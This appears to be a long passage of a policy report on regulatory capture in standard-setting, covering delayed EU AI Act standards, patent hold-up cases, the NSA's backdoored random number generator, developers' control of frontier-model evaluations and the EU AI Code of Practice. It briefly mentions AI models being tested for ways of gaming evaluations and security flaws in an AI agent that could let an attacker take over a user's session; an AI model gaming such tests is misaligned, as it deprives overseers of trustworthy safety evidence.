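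On 30 September 2025, the joint technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed new AI projects that the Commission had not requested, so that experts could concentrate on the late ones. Emergency measures in mid-October set up a small drafting group for six late texts and let drafts skip the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC said they aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

ETUC's November newsletter reports that some of the committee's experts raised concerns about these decisions and that its chair drew up a plan to address them. The decisions carry risks. A small group of people who are already active could be less balanced than the committee as a whole, because they tend to have employers who pay for their time. The working groups still see the drafts, but they have less influence commenting on a finished text than helping to write it. Skipping the formal vote also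 leaves objections from the enquiry to the next edition, while companies may already be following the first.

CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the enquiry remains open to everyone. That defence is reasonable for a standard that is already late, but skipping a vote saves time only at the end of the process. Farrell and Simcoe cite a similar attempt at the IEC. By 1994, the IEC had cut approval and publication time by 60%, but drafting took about as long as before.

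The drafts soon fell behind the new timetable as well:

| Draft | Plan in December 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | Finish the draft by mid-December | Went to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | Enquiry on 23 January 2026 | Went to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight | Enquiry on 23 January 2026, in one document with logging | Split into two drafts, both still in development in July 2026 |
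| Conformity assessment | Enquiry by February 2026 | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry on 11 February 2026 | Missing from the July 2026 list of major projects |

According to European Parliament Research, only the quality management standard, EN 18286, was finished by late October 2026. The other standards will almost certainly miss the target. The small drafting group cannot take credit for EN 18286, because the working group had unanimously agreed on that draft on 14 October 2025, the day the technical boards began their meeting.

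### The postponement and who gained from it

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards that were supposed to tell companies how to comply were not ready. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties start only once standards or other support tools were available.

In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council adopted an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, that sets later dates instead. It delays duties for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and law enforcement by 16 months, to December 2027, and duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates high-risk systems too heavily, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gained time.

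The delay served incumbents, because every company that sells high-risk systems could put off the cost of compliance. It also helped their smaller competitors, who would have struggled more to interpret the law without standards. The people the Act protects, such as job applicants, lost more than a year of protection. Frontier developers benefited mainly where they or their customers sell high-risk systems, since the separate duties for general-purpose models had already applied since August 2025.

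In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. This shows that companies lobbied for a delay, but not that anyone slowed down the standards to get one.

The long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best evidence that companies slowed down the standards, although a company that wants its preferred text adopted quickly is not trying to stall. Its opponents' refusal to accept that text contributed to the delay as much as its own persistence did. The quality management standard was also the first one finished, so the dispute alone cannot explain why the others were even later, though it may have taken up time that the same working group needed for risk management and conformity assessment.

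On current evidence, the delay therefore fails the second question of the three-part test, because nobody has shown that incumbents' influence caused it. A short deadline, inexperienced drafters and a shortage of experts could explain most of it. Incumbents did have considerable influence, and the public would probably have been better off with standards on time or with temporary rules from the Commission. Outsiders might learn more from the 400 requests on risk management if they could see who made them and how the group answered.

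The Commission's original proposal would have given companies a stronger reason to stall, because each month without a standard could have delayed their duties by another month. With set dates, a company that delays a standard risks having to comply without one. Set dates discourage stalling only if companies believe the dates will hold, and the EU has already moved them once.

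## Control of what a standard depends on: patents, test methods and access to models

Packing a meeting and holding out both exploit a committee's decision rule. A company with one vote, or none, can still control a standard if it owns something the standard depends on, such as a patent on a technique in the text or the only data that show whether a test works.

### Standard-essential patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years. It is standard-essential if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. ETSI, the European telecom standards body, has a narrow definition under which avoiding the patent must be impossible on "technical (but not commercial) grounds". If a manufacturer could avoid a patent by using a design that tripled the price of its phones, the patent would not be essential in ETSI's sense.

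These patents gain value when a committee publishes its standard. Suppose a patented technique saves 10 cents per phone compared with a free alternative. Before the committee chooses, the owner can charge at most 10 cents per phone. Once every manufacturer has built the technique into its chips and switching would cost 5 euros per phone, the owner can charge almost 5 euros.

Most standards bodies therefore ask patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. *The History of the ETSI IPR Policy* (Pocknell and Djavaherian) traces the idea to a 1932 rule under which the body now called ANSI accepted a patented design only if the owner would license it in a way that avoided "monopolistic tendencies".

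### GSM

European telephone operators tried to settle patent licensing terms before they bought any equipment for GSM, the digital mobile system they planned in the 1980s. In 1987, operators from 15 countries signed an agreement to launch it. *Patenting and Voluntary Standards* (Iversen 2001) describes the terms they then put to suppliers, which required them to license their essential patents free of charge within the operators' region and on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms elsewhere. The operators could demand this because together they were the entire market.

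Motorola refused. It had little business in Europe to lose, and it claimed to hold between two dozen and 30 essential patents, three times as many as its nearest rival. Manufacturers could not design around the patents because GSM was compulsory for mobile networks in the EU market. The operators feared that Motorola was holding the standard to ransom, and Motorola accused them of acting as a cartel, both with some justification.

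Motorola preferred cross-licences, in which two companies let each other use their patents. That suited Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel, which had valuable patents to trade, but a manufacturer without such patents had nothing to offer. By 1996, those four companies and Motorola had about 85% of the market for GSM networks and phones. Selian's *3G Mobile Licensing Policy* reports that GSM had 89% of Europe's mobile subscribers in 1999, so a supplier shut out of GSM was shut out of most of the European market.

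The cross-licences cannot explain all of that concentration, because the same companies had developed much of the technology and some already supplied the operators. Iversen also points out that royalties in the EU were not prohibitive and that GSM spread to many countries. This is good evidence that phone buyers did well, but weak evidence about the effect on manufacturers that never entered the market.

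Motorola did all this without changing the text of the standard. The three-part test for capture checks whether the text changed, so it would miss a company that only controls who can afford to follow the standard.

ETSI took over GSM in 1989 and spent several years developing a patent policy. *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure* (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2000) notes that the designers of GSM wanted to keep any single owner from blocking the standard, yet it ended up with many essential patents. In 1993, ETSI adopted a rule that members had to license their essential patents unless they objected within 180 days of the start of work on a standard. American companies complained to the European Commission, and ETSI replaced the rule in 1994. Under the new policy, members must make reasonable efforts to tell ETSI about their essential patents,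 and ETSI asks each owner for a written promise to license them on FRAND terms. If an owner refuses, ETSI looks for another technique and may stop work on the standard.

The policy did not reduce the number of patents. *The effect of strategic patenting on cumulative innovation in UMTS standardization* (Bekkers and West, 2006) compared GSM with UMTS, its third-generation successor, six years after the first stable version of each.

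| | GSM | UMTS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners of patents declared essential | 23 | 73 |
| Patents declared essential | 140 | 1,227 |
| Estimated total royalty | 0–13% | 20% |

Nokia, Ericsson, Qualcomm and InterDigital declared 888 of the UMTS patents, or 72%. These are the owners' own claims, and Bekkers and West cite an estimate that only about a fifth of declared third-generation patents were essential. Six companies said they owned essential patents but didn't list them. A patent pool, which offers many owners' patents in a single licence, could have simplified licensing, but only seven of the 73 owners joined.

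The policy also did not define "fair" or "reasonable". Pocknell and Djavaherian, two lawyers who specialize in licensing standard-essential patents, cite a finding that about three quarters of all lawsuits over such patents involve ETSI's policy. Companies still disagree about whether a patent owner may refuse to license component makers, and whether royalties should reflect the value of the invention or of the product that uses it. Pocknell and Djavaherian argue from the policy's drafting history that ETSI meant licences to be available to everyone who uses a standard.

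The promise does give authorities something to enforce. In April 2014, the European Commission found that Motorola Mobility, then owned by Google, had abused its position by refusing Apple a licence and then suing it for infringement (Sterling, 2014). The patents concerned an extension of GSM, according to JD Supra. The Commission imposed no fine.

### Rambus

A disclosure rule protects a committee only if its members know what they have to disclose. Rambus, a small company that designs computer memory and licenses the designs, applied for a broad patent in April 1990. It joined JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips, in February 1992. JEDEC approved one memory standard in 1993 and was considering features for the next one when Rambus left in June 1996. The two standards eventually included four techniques over which Rambus claimed patent rights. From 1999, Rambus told manufacturers that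 they needed licences, and by then they had little choice. Products that followed the two standards came to make up 90% of production.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled in 2006 that Rambus had deliberately misled JEDEC and unlawfully gained a monopoly. In 2007, it capped Rambus's royalties at 0.25% of the price of chips that followed the older standard and 0.5% for the newer one. Both caps fell to zero after three years.

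In *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C.* (2008), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned both decisions. The FTC had found that, if Rambus had been open, JEDEC would either have chosen other techniques or have demanded a promise of reasonable royalties, but it could not say which. The court assumed that keeping rival techniques out of the standard would have harmed competition. But it reasoned that if JEDEC would have chosen Rambus's techniques anyway, the deception had only let Rambus charge more, which US monopoly law does not forbid. The court added that high prices tend to attract competitors. This is true in most markets, but much less so where a competing technique would not comply with the standard.

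The court also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules. The written policy covered patents and pending applications, but the FTC's case depended heavily on amendments that Rambus had planned but not yet filed. Some former committee members remembered a duty to disclose such plans, though another did not. An earlier court had found "a staggering lack of defining details" in the policy.

The FTC petitioned the Supreme Court to review the decision (*Federal Trade Commission v. Rambus Incorporated*), but the court declined in February 2009. The European Commission did not prove its case, but it got Rambus to agree in December 2009 to cap its royalties worldwide for five years, at 1.5% for the newer types of memory.

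Clear disclosure rules make an ambush like this harder, because a committee that knows about a patent can choose another technique or bargain while it still has alternatives. The rules do not set a price for using the patent or bind companies that never join. They also encourage owners to declare too many patents, since falsely claiming that a patent is essential has few consequences, while omitting one may lead to litigation.

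### The NSA's random number generator

Expertise can give one party as much control over a standard as a patent can, but no register lists who has that expertise. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST published four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. ISO and IEC had included the same method in an international standard in 2005.

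The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s* that changes at every step. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases most of the result as its output. It then multiplies *P* by *s* to get the next secret number. An outsider who sees only the output cannot work out *s*.

The weakness is that whoever chooses the points can pick a number *d* and set *P* = *d* × *Q*. Because each output leaves out only 16 bits, they can try all 65,536 possibilities to recover *s* × *Q* and use the next output to check which guess was right. Multiplying *s* × *Q* by *d* gives *s* × *P*, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output.

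In 2004, while the method was still in draft, a NIST cryptographer asked where *Q* came from. A consultant who had worked on the method replied that *Q* was in effect a public key made from a random private one, and that the NSA did not want him to publicly discuss another way of choosing it. NIST kept the method, even after Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the weakness at a conference in 2007. The standard let companies generate their own points, but products generally had to use the published ones to pass the government's certification tests.

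NIST advised against the method only in September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. According to one memo, the NSA had become the standard's sole editor. NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knows *d*, but the danger was real. In 2015, the network company Juniper found that intruders had altered its firewalls, and researchers discovered that the intruders had replaced *Q* with their own point.

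Although this was not capture by an industry, since the NSA is a state agency, it shows that a public draft and a formal review achieve little when the reviewers defer to one expert party. The experts who examined the affair for NIST in 2014 recommended that the agency hire more cryptographers, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. A committee that writes a safety test for an unreleased AI model is in a weaker position than the cryptographers outside NIST, who at least had the whole method in front of them.

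### What frontier developers hold

Patents have played little part in AI safety standards so far. What a committee on frontier AI cannot easily do without is mostly unpublished.

| What developers hold | Why a committee needs it | What outsiders can use instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased models | To check that a test works on the newest abilities | Released models, which are usually weaker |
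| Internal evaluation data | To set a limit and estimate how often a test is wrong | Their own trials, at their own expense |
| Computing power | To run long tests many times | Rented computers |
| Staff who train models | To spot ways of gaming a test | Former employees and academic researchers |

Computing power is probably the weakest of these means of control. In 2025, a Princeton-led team ran nine models through nine benchmarks, more than 21,000 attempts in all, for about $40,000. Longer tests cost more, but a university that could never train a frontier model can still afford a good deal of testing.

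Access to models and data matters more, and a committee has less protection against being denied it than against patents. A patent is public and eventually expires, and its owner can promise to license it, whereas ETSI's policy expressly excludes confidential information and trade secrets. Under such a policy, the developers on the second invented committee would have broken no rule by withholding their trials of the pathogen test.

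Real developers run similar trials. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic designed the trial, ran it and decided what the result meant for its own safeguards. The result led it to release the model with stricter safeguards, so a developer that controls the evidence does not always decide leniently. But a committee that wanted to turn the trial into a standard would need the scoring guide and a version of the model without its usual refusals, and only Anthropic could supply both.

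The EU's Code of Practice leaves the choice of tests largely to developers. Signatories must evaluate their models with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code lists suitable methods, such as question sets, simulations and trials of how much a model helps people, but it does not prescribe a particular test for each danger. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks explains how to choose, run and report a benchmark, but it also leaves the choice to the tester.

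Outside groups design some of the tests that developers use. The non-profit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology in April 2025, with questions written by virologists, and several developers have used it. But developers also work out common testing practices through their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. A phrase like "state of the art" in a code therefore refers to practices that developers heavily influence, even if none of them sat on the committee that wrote the code.

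The Code normally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model as well, and to give them suitable access, time and resources. The two main exceptions are when the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, and when the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable in a small field, but the company conducts the search itself.

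### AI safety institutes as a public source of expertise

Governments could reduce this dependence by employing their own experts. Fort (2024) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that this job should go to the institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries set up to test advanced models. These institutes have technical staff and the standing of a public body, already work with each other across borders, and can bring together a country's companies and researchers. Because they do not rely on selling standards for income, as ISO and IEC partly do, they can publish their work for free.

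Fort proposes three groupings, which could operate side by side:

| Who takes part | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten countries and the EU, which signed a declaration in Seoul in 2024 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
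| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

In Fort's ratings, which are her own judgements, safety thresholds involve the largest value judgement of the three examples, yet she assigns them to the grouping with the least legitimacy. She does so because like-minded countries are more likely to agree on how much risk to accept. A threshold would therefore be easier to write, but it would be harder to justify to everyone outside the grouping.

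The institutes had done little standards work when Fort wrote. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists standards among their core functions but notes that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. Britain had committed about £100 million and hired dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Araujo and colleagues also report criticism that the institutes duplicate existing standards bodies and that their close relationship with industry might affect their impartiality.

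The American institute has since written guidance that a standards committee could build on, including a second draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, published in January 2025, and the January 2026 draft on benchmarks. Between the two, the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main point of contact for testing. Its new mission included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It can still be an excellent source of test methods, but that mission gives other countries good reason to check its advice, just as NIST should have checked the NSA's.

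Britain's institute has mainly contributed tools and findings. In 2024, it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which other institutes and several developers have adopted. Outsiders can examine the code and, if they have access to the model, repeat a test. The clearest British contribution to a formal standard came from officials elsewhere in government, who wrote a code of practice on AI cybersecurity. They took it to ETSI, which published a specification based on it in April 2025. At least in fields where it already has its own experts, a public body can thus supply the first draft, an advantage that companies have often had.

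Both institutes began testing unreleased models by agreement with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024 that covered major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model that autumn and an OpenAI model soon afterwards. Access later deepened in some cases. In 2025, OpenAI gave the British institute versions of its systems with some safeguards switched off and showed it the internal reasoning of a safety monitor. The American institute found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within a business day.

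This work gives public officials first-hand knowledge of frontier models, which NIST lacked in cryptography. It is less useful to a standards committee if the developer decides which model the institute sees, how long it has access and what it may publish. If the developer declines to renew a voluntary testing agreement, the institute has no claim comparable to that of a phone maker that needs an essential patent, which can go to court to enforce the owner's FRAND promise.

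## Choosing the forum: what happens when companies can take the work elsewhere

A company that dislikes a committee's direction can take the work to another standards body, without having to win the vote, outlast its opponents or own a patent. The threat to leave may be enough to change the committee's direction, because few would follow a standard written without the main companies in the field.

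Suppose two bodies could each write a safety test. The strict body's test costs a developer 10 million euros per model, the lenient body's costs 2 million, and moving the work costs another 1 million. If regulators and customers accept either test, the developer will leave unless the strict body cuts the cost of its test to 3 million. The threat of leaving may therefore be enough to make the strict body weaken its test. But if its test also brings a legal advantage that saves the developer 5 million in lawyers' fees, the test can cost up to 8 million before the developer has a financial reason to leave.

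In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole model a company that picks the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users to adopt its technology. A company with an excellent product can go to a lenient body, while one with a doubtful product needs a stricter body's approval and has to make concessions to get it. This protects users because they can refuse a bad product. Since a safety standard mostly protects people other than the users, an AI developer with a doubtful model has less reason to seek out a strict body.

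Mueller and Yoo count competition between standards bodies as an advantage, and it often is. Companies do no harm by leaving a slow body for a better one if the people affected can compare the two. Incumbents have captured the process if, by leaving or threatening to leave, they get a standard that serves the public worse than one the old body could have put into effect.

### OSI and TCP/IP

In 1977, ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards that would let computers from any manufacturer communicate. Governments and computer makers supported it, partly to avoid depending on IBM's networking products. National telephone monopolies also took part. They wanted the network to set up a connection before any data moved, as in a phone call, which would have kept them in control. Many computer specialists preferred to send independent packets and leave the rest to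 the computers at each end. The committees accommodated both camps, and one layer of OSI ended up with five versions.

Meanwhile, researchers paid by the US Department of Defense had built a working alternative, TCP/IP. Their network, ARPANET, switched to it in January 1983, and a widely used version of the Unix operating system included it the same year. The IETF, which took over development of TCP/IP after 1986, gave its documents away, whereas ISO sold its standards. The IETF also required independently written programs to work together before a specification could advance.

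Governments backed OSI, which lost to TCP/IP. From August 1990, the US government required its agencies to buy networking products that supported OSI. Many agencies bought them but kept using TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

Influence shifted from national standards bodies, telephone administrations and the European governments that had invested heavily in OSI to engineers with time and a network connection, most of them American. The IETF's own leaders also lost power. In 1992, its senior board proposed basing the next version of the Internet Protocol on an OSI protocol. Participants revolted because the board had decided without them, and they took away its power to approve standards.

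This exit was harmless because the strongest incumbents, IBM and the telephone monopolies, did not control the winning forum, and network operators could try both technologies and keep the one that worked. The winner, TCP/IP, was still worse than OSI in at least one respect. It allowed only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the central pool ran out in 2011, while OSI addresses could be five times as long.

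### The browser makers and the W3C

In 2004, the W3C was working on XHTML 2, a cleaner language for web pages that would have been incompatible with existing pages. Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML, the language pages already used, to support applications such as email. Most participants at a W3C workshop that June voted against the idea. Within days, people from Mozilla, Opera and Apple announced their own group, WHATWG.

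The W3C changed course in 2007 and adopted WHATWG's draft as the starting point for HTML5. Two years later, it gave up on XHTML 2. The two bodies then published competing versions of HTML, but browser makers followed WHATWG's, so the W3C's version had little effect where the two differed. In May 2019, the W3C agreed to stop publishing its own version and endorse WHATWG's.

Anyone can propose a change to a WHATWG standard for free, which makes WHATWG more open than the W3C, where members pay to join. But a new feature needs support from at least two browser engine makers and no strong objection from another. A steering group of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla settles disputes. Publishers, universities and disability groups could vote as W3C members, but they have no vote at WHATWG and can only argue their case.

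Accessibility specialists wanted to keep longdesc, an HTML feature that links a complicated image to a full description for blind readers, but WHATWG dropped it because authors rarely used it correctly. The W3C endorsed it separately in 2015, but browser makers did not have to support it.

The public still gained from the exit overall. WHATWG described in detail how browsers should handle badly written pages, so a page now looks much the same in every browser, and XHTML 2 would probably have failed anyway. But the W3C later had to bargain with companies that had already shown they could manage without it. Tim Berners-Lee defended the W3C's copy-protection standard in 2017 partly by arguing that browser makers would otherwise have built the feature elsewhere.

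### Where companies and governments are writing rules for frontier AI

A standard for frontier AI takes effect only if developers implement it, just as a web standard depends on browser makers. As of late 2026, frontier developers can choose among at least six forums.

| Forum | Who belongs | Who pays | Who decides | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SC 42 | National standards bodies | National bodies; experts' employers | National bodies vote on drafts by experts | None until a law or contract refers to the standard |
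| JTC 21 | European national bodies | National bodies; employers; some EU grants | Weighted national vote on drafts by experts | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission cites the standard |
| EU Code of Practice | No members; about 1,000 participants | European Commission | 13 independent experts wrote it; the Commission and member states assessed it | A recognized way to show compliance, without the presumption |
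| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers | Its members | Its members | None |
| NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No members | US government | The agency, after public comment | None; guidance is voluntary |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Companies and other organizations | Its members | A board controls the budget; each project's maintainers control the text | None, but incompatible products lose customers |

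Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes reports on topics such as testing models for biological risks. The companies that run these tests can put the reports into practice quickly because their own employees write them. But outsiders have no vote, so developers could agree on a weak test more easily there than in any other forum.

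In February 2026, the NIST center launched an initiative on AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or making purchases. The center plans to study how to secure and identify agents, but it wants industry to lead standards work and intends to support open protocols.

Companies had already written several of those protocols. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following spring. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new group within the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects to the group. Google had already given the Linux Foundation a protocol that lets agents communicate with each other.

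Moving a protocol to a neutral organization stops its inventor from changing it to hurt rivals, but the move comes after the inventor has made the basic design choices. Most of these are engineering choices that users can judge for themselves, but a few concern safety. Under the 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol, for instance, a person "should" be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool. In technical specifications, "should" means that something is recommended but not required.

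Only the EU's Code of Practice both sets out what a frontier developer must do before a release and has the backing of a public authority.

### How the Code of Practice came about

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that lawmakers added general-purpose models to the AI Act late in the negotiations and left the duties vague. The Code had to supply the detail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

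The chairs of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI wrote the text themselves. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. It also says the AI Office chose the chairs partly for their lack of financial interests. Formally, companies had less control than in an ordinary standards committee, where their employees can edit the draft. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

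That complaint comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl that draws on interviews and leaked lobby papers. It reports that model providers attended their own workshops with the chairs, while about 350 other organizations attended large online meetings. Nearly half of the companies invited to the workshops were American. Participants in the large meetings submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the chairs should answer, but they could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meeting. Several sources said the organizers never shared the minutes of the provider workshops, despite promising to.

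Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and learned there that only minor changes were still possible. The Commission had also hired three consultancies to help run the process, all with business ties to model providers. One had recently won a Microsoft partner award. According to insiders, the consultants organized meetings and summarized written comments, so they did not control the text directly but could affect what the chairs noticed. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the campaigners planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman that June.

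The European Commission justified the separate workshops by calling providers the "main addressees" of the Code. That is a fair reason to meet providers separately, since only they know how some of the measures would work in practice, but it does not explain why other participants could not read the minutes.

Access became more unequal near the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that leading US companies had seen the latest version when other participants had not. Nemitz had just retired as a director at the Commission. In July, members of the European Parliament objected that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament about significant changes (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

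The companies' main leverage was that they did not have to sign the Code. Some officials measured success by signatures, so a refusal would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the big companies' signatures. Early in 2025, Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google expressed doubts.

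### Did the providers weaken it?

Comparing the drafts gives a mixed answer.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final Code, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Second draft: every signatory must assess it. Third: optional | Not on the fixed list, but signatories must look for further systemic risks, including to fundamental rights |
| Training data from third parties | Second: copyright due diligence. Third: "reasonable efforts" to get information | No such measure |
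| Output that infringes copyright | Third: "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use |
| Copyright policy | Second: publish it. Third: encouragement to publish a summary | As in the third draft |
| Outside evaluation before release | Third: mandatory, with exceptions | Mandatory, with exceptions |
| Security against hackers working for states | Third: research and introduce stronger protection | No such commitment |
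| Staff who report risks to authorities | Third: a separate commitment not to retaliate | One example of a healthy "risk culture" |

The number of safety commitments also fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final text, though the drafters merged some of them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures, which are more detailed than commitments, across the whole text.

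The change on discrimination is the best evidence for the charge. Google and Microsoft had each asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the drafters reasoned that a developer cannot foresee the countless uses of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible for discrimination. That is a serious argument, but the industry also made it, and products do inherit bias from the model. The final text restored part of what the second draft had required.

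The code's copyright chapter became weaker in some respects and stricter in others. COMMUNIA (2025), a group that campaigns for the public domain, found that the third draft dropped public disclosure and the final version did not restore it. But the law firm Freshfields, which lists the changes in *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged that the final chapter "significantly raises the bar" compared with the third draft. The industry association CCIA complained that some of the copyright provisions had become more demanding.

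On safety, the clearest loss is a commitment to stronger security. The third draft committed companies to work towards level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND, which means protection against routine operations by the most capable states. Level 3 means protection against criminal gangs and insiders. Inside Global Tech's *AI Office publishes final version of the Code of Practice for general-purpose* (2025) notes that the final Code leaves out the level 4 commitment. The final Code also drops a commitment by larger companies to share good practice in evaluation. Both commitments would have cost money, and sharing practice would also have helped smaller competitors.

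The EU's Code of Practice kept its requirement for outside evaluation despite opposition from companies. Industry groups had called the requirement burdensome, and Technology's Legal Edge reports discussions about removing it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* considers this requirement and the duty to publish summaries of safety reports an improvement on what developers were doing. Several developers had published no safety framework.

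Providers clearly had disproportionate influence over the process, which probably caused at least the change on discrimination. Whether this left the public worse off depends on what else was possible. If the second draft had been kept and nobody had signed it, the result might have been weaker still. But Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission did not need signatures. It could have given the Code general validity across the EU or written its own rules, and companies would have had to comply with the AI Act in any case. The stricter text was therefore legally feasible, but the Commission would have had to be willing to impose it during a trade dispute with Washington.

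The Code is best described as partly captured. Industry pressure weakened some provisions, but the final text is still more demanding for frontier developers than any formal standard. Independent drafters probably deserve much of the credit, because on an ordinary committee the companies that opposed outside evaluation could have blocked consensus on it.

### Who signed, and what has happened since

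By September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list was down from 28 in the spring because eight small organizations had left and one had joined, none of them a frontier developer.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach", as TechInformed reported. Meta did not sign, and no Chinese company was on the list of signatories. All of these companies must still comply with the AI Act if they offer models in the EU, and those that have not signed must show their compliance in other ways. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Legal advantages like these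 let a strict body keep its members, and they were evidently enough to persuade most frontier developers to sign.

The Commission and the member states confirmed the Code as adequate in August 2025. Since then, the argument has moved to what its general phrases mean. Signatories have formed a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Companies could gain influence there that they did not have over the text, because civil society groups do not sign codes for model providers. The Commission has also commissioned or published its own interpretations. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from October, gives a detailed checklist for deciding who inside a company is responsible for managing risk.

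The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which three organizations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked the EU to enforce the Code fully and build the capacity to check what companies declare about themselves.

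The forum may change again. The third draft described the Code as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard. If the Commission requests one, the work would probably pass from independent drafters to committees in which company employees can draft the text.

### Do large companies prefer ISO because it asks less?

In JTC 21, the choice of forum has become a dispute over whose text to start from. Agreements between the European and international bodies give priority to international standards where they meet European needs. Corporate Europe Observatory cites 2023 CEN-CENELEC figures showing that 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of ISO or IEC texts. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones.

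An expert who sat on both ISO/IEC's SC 42 and the European committee JTC 21 said that requirements cost companies a lot of money, and that lobbying had kept many ISO/IEC provisions as recommendations rather than requirements. Only requirements can support a presumption of conformity. The expert also said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged ISO's definition of risk, but people in JTC 21 objected that companies could use it to weigh people's rights against profit. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that global companies wanted European standards to stay close to international ones and that many participants preferred best practice to enforceable requirements.

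A single world standard lowers costs for companies that sell abroad, but not for everyone. A company that sells in ten markets with ten different standards needs ten sets of documents and perhaps ten audits, which a small exporter can afford less easily than Microsoft can. A small firm that sells only at home saves nothing. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties thinks international texts mainly help companies that operate in several jurisdictions.

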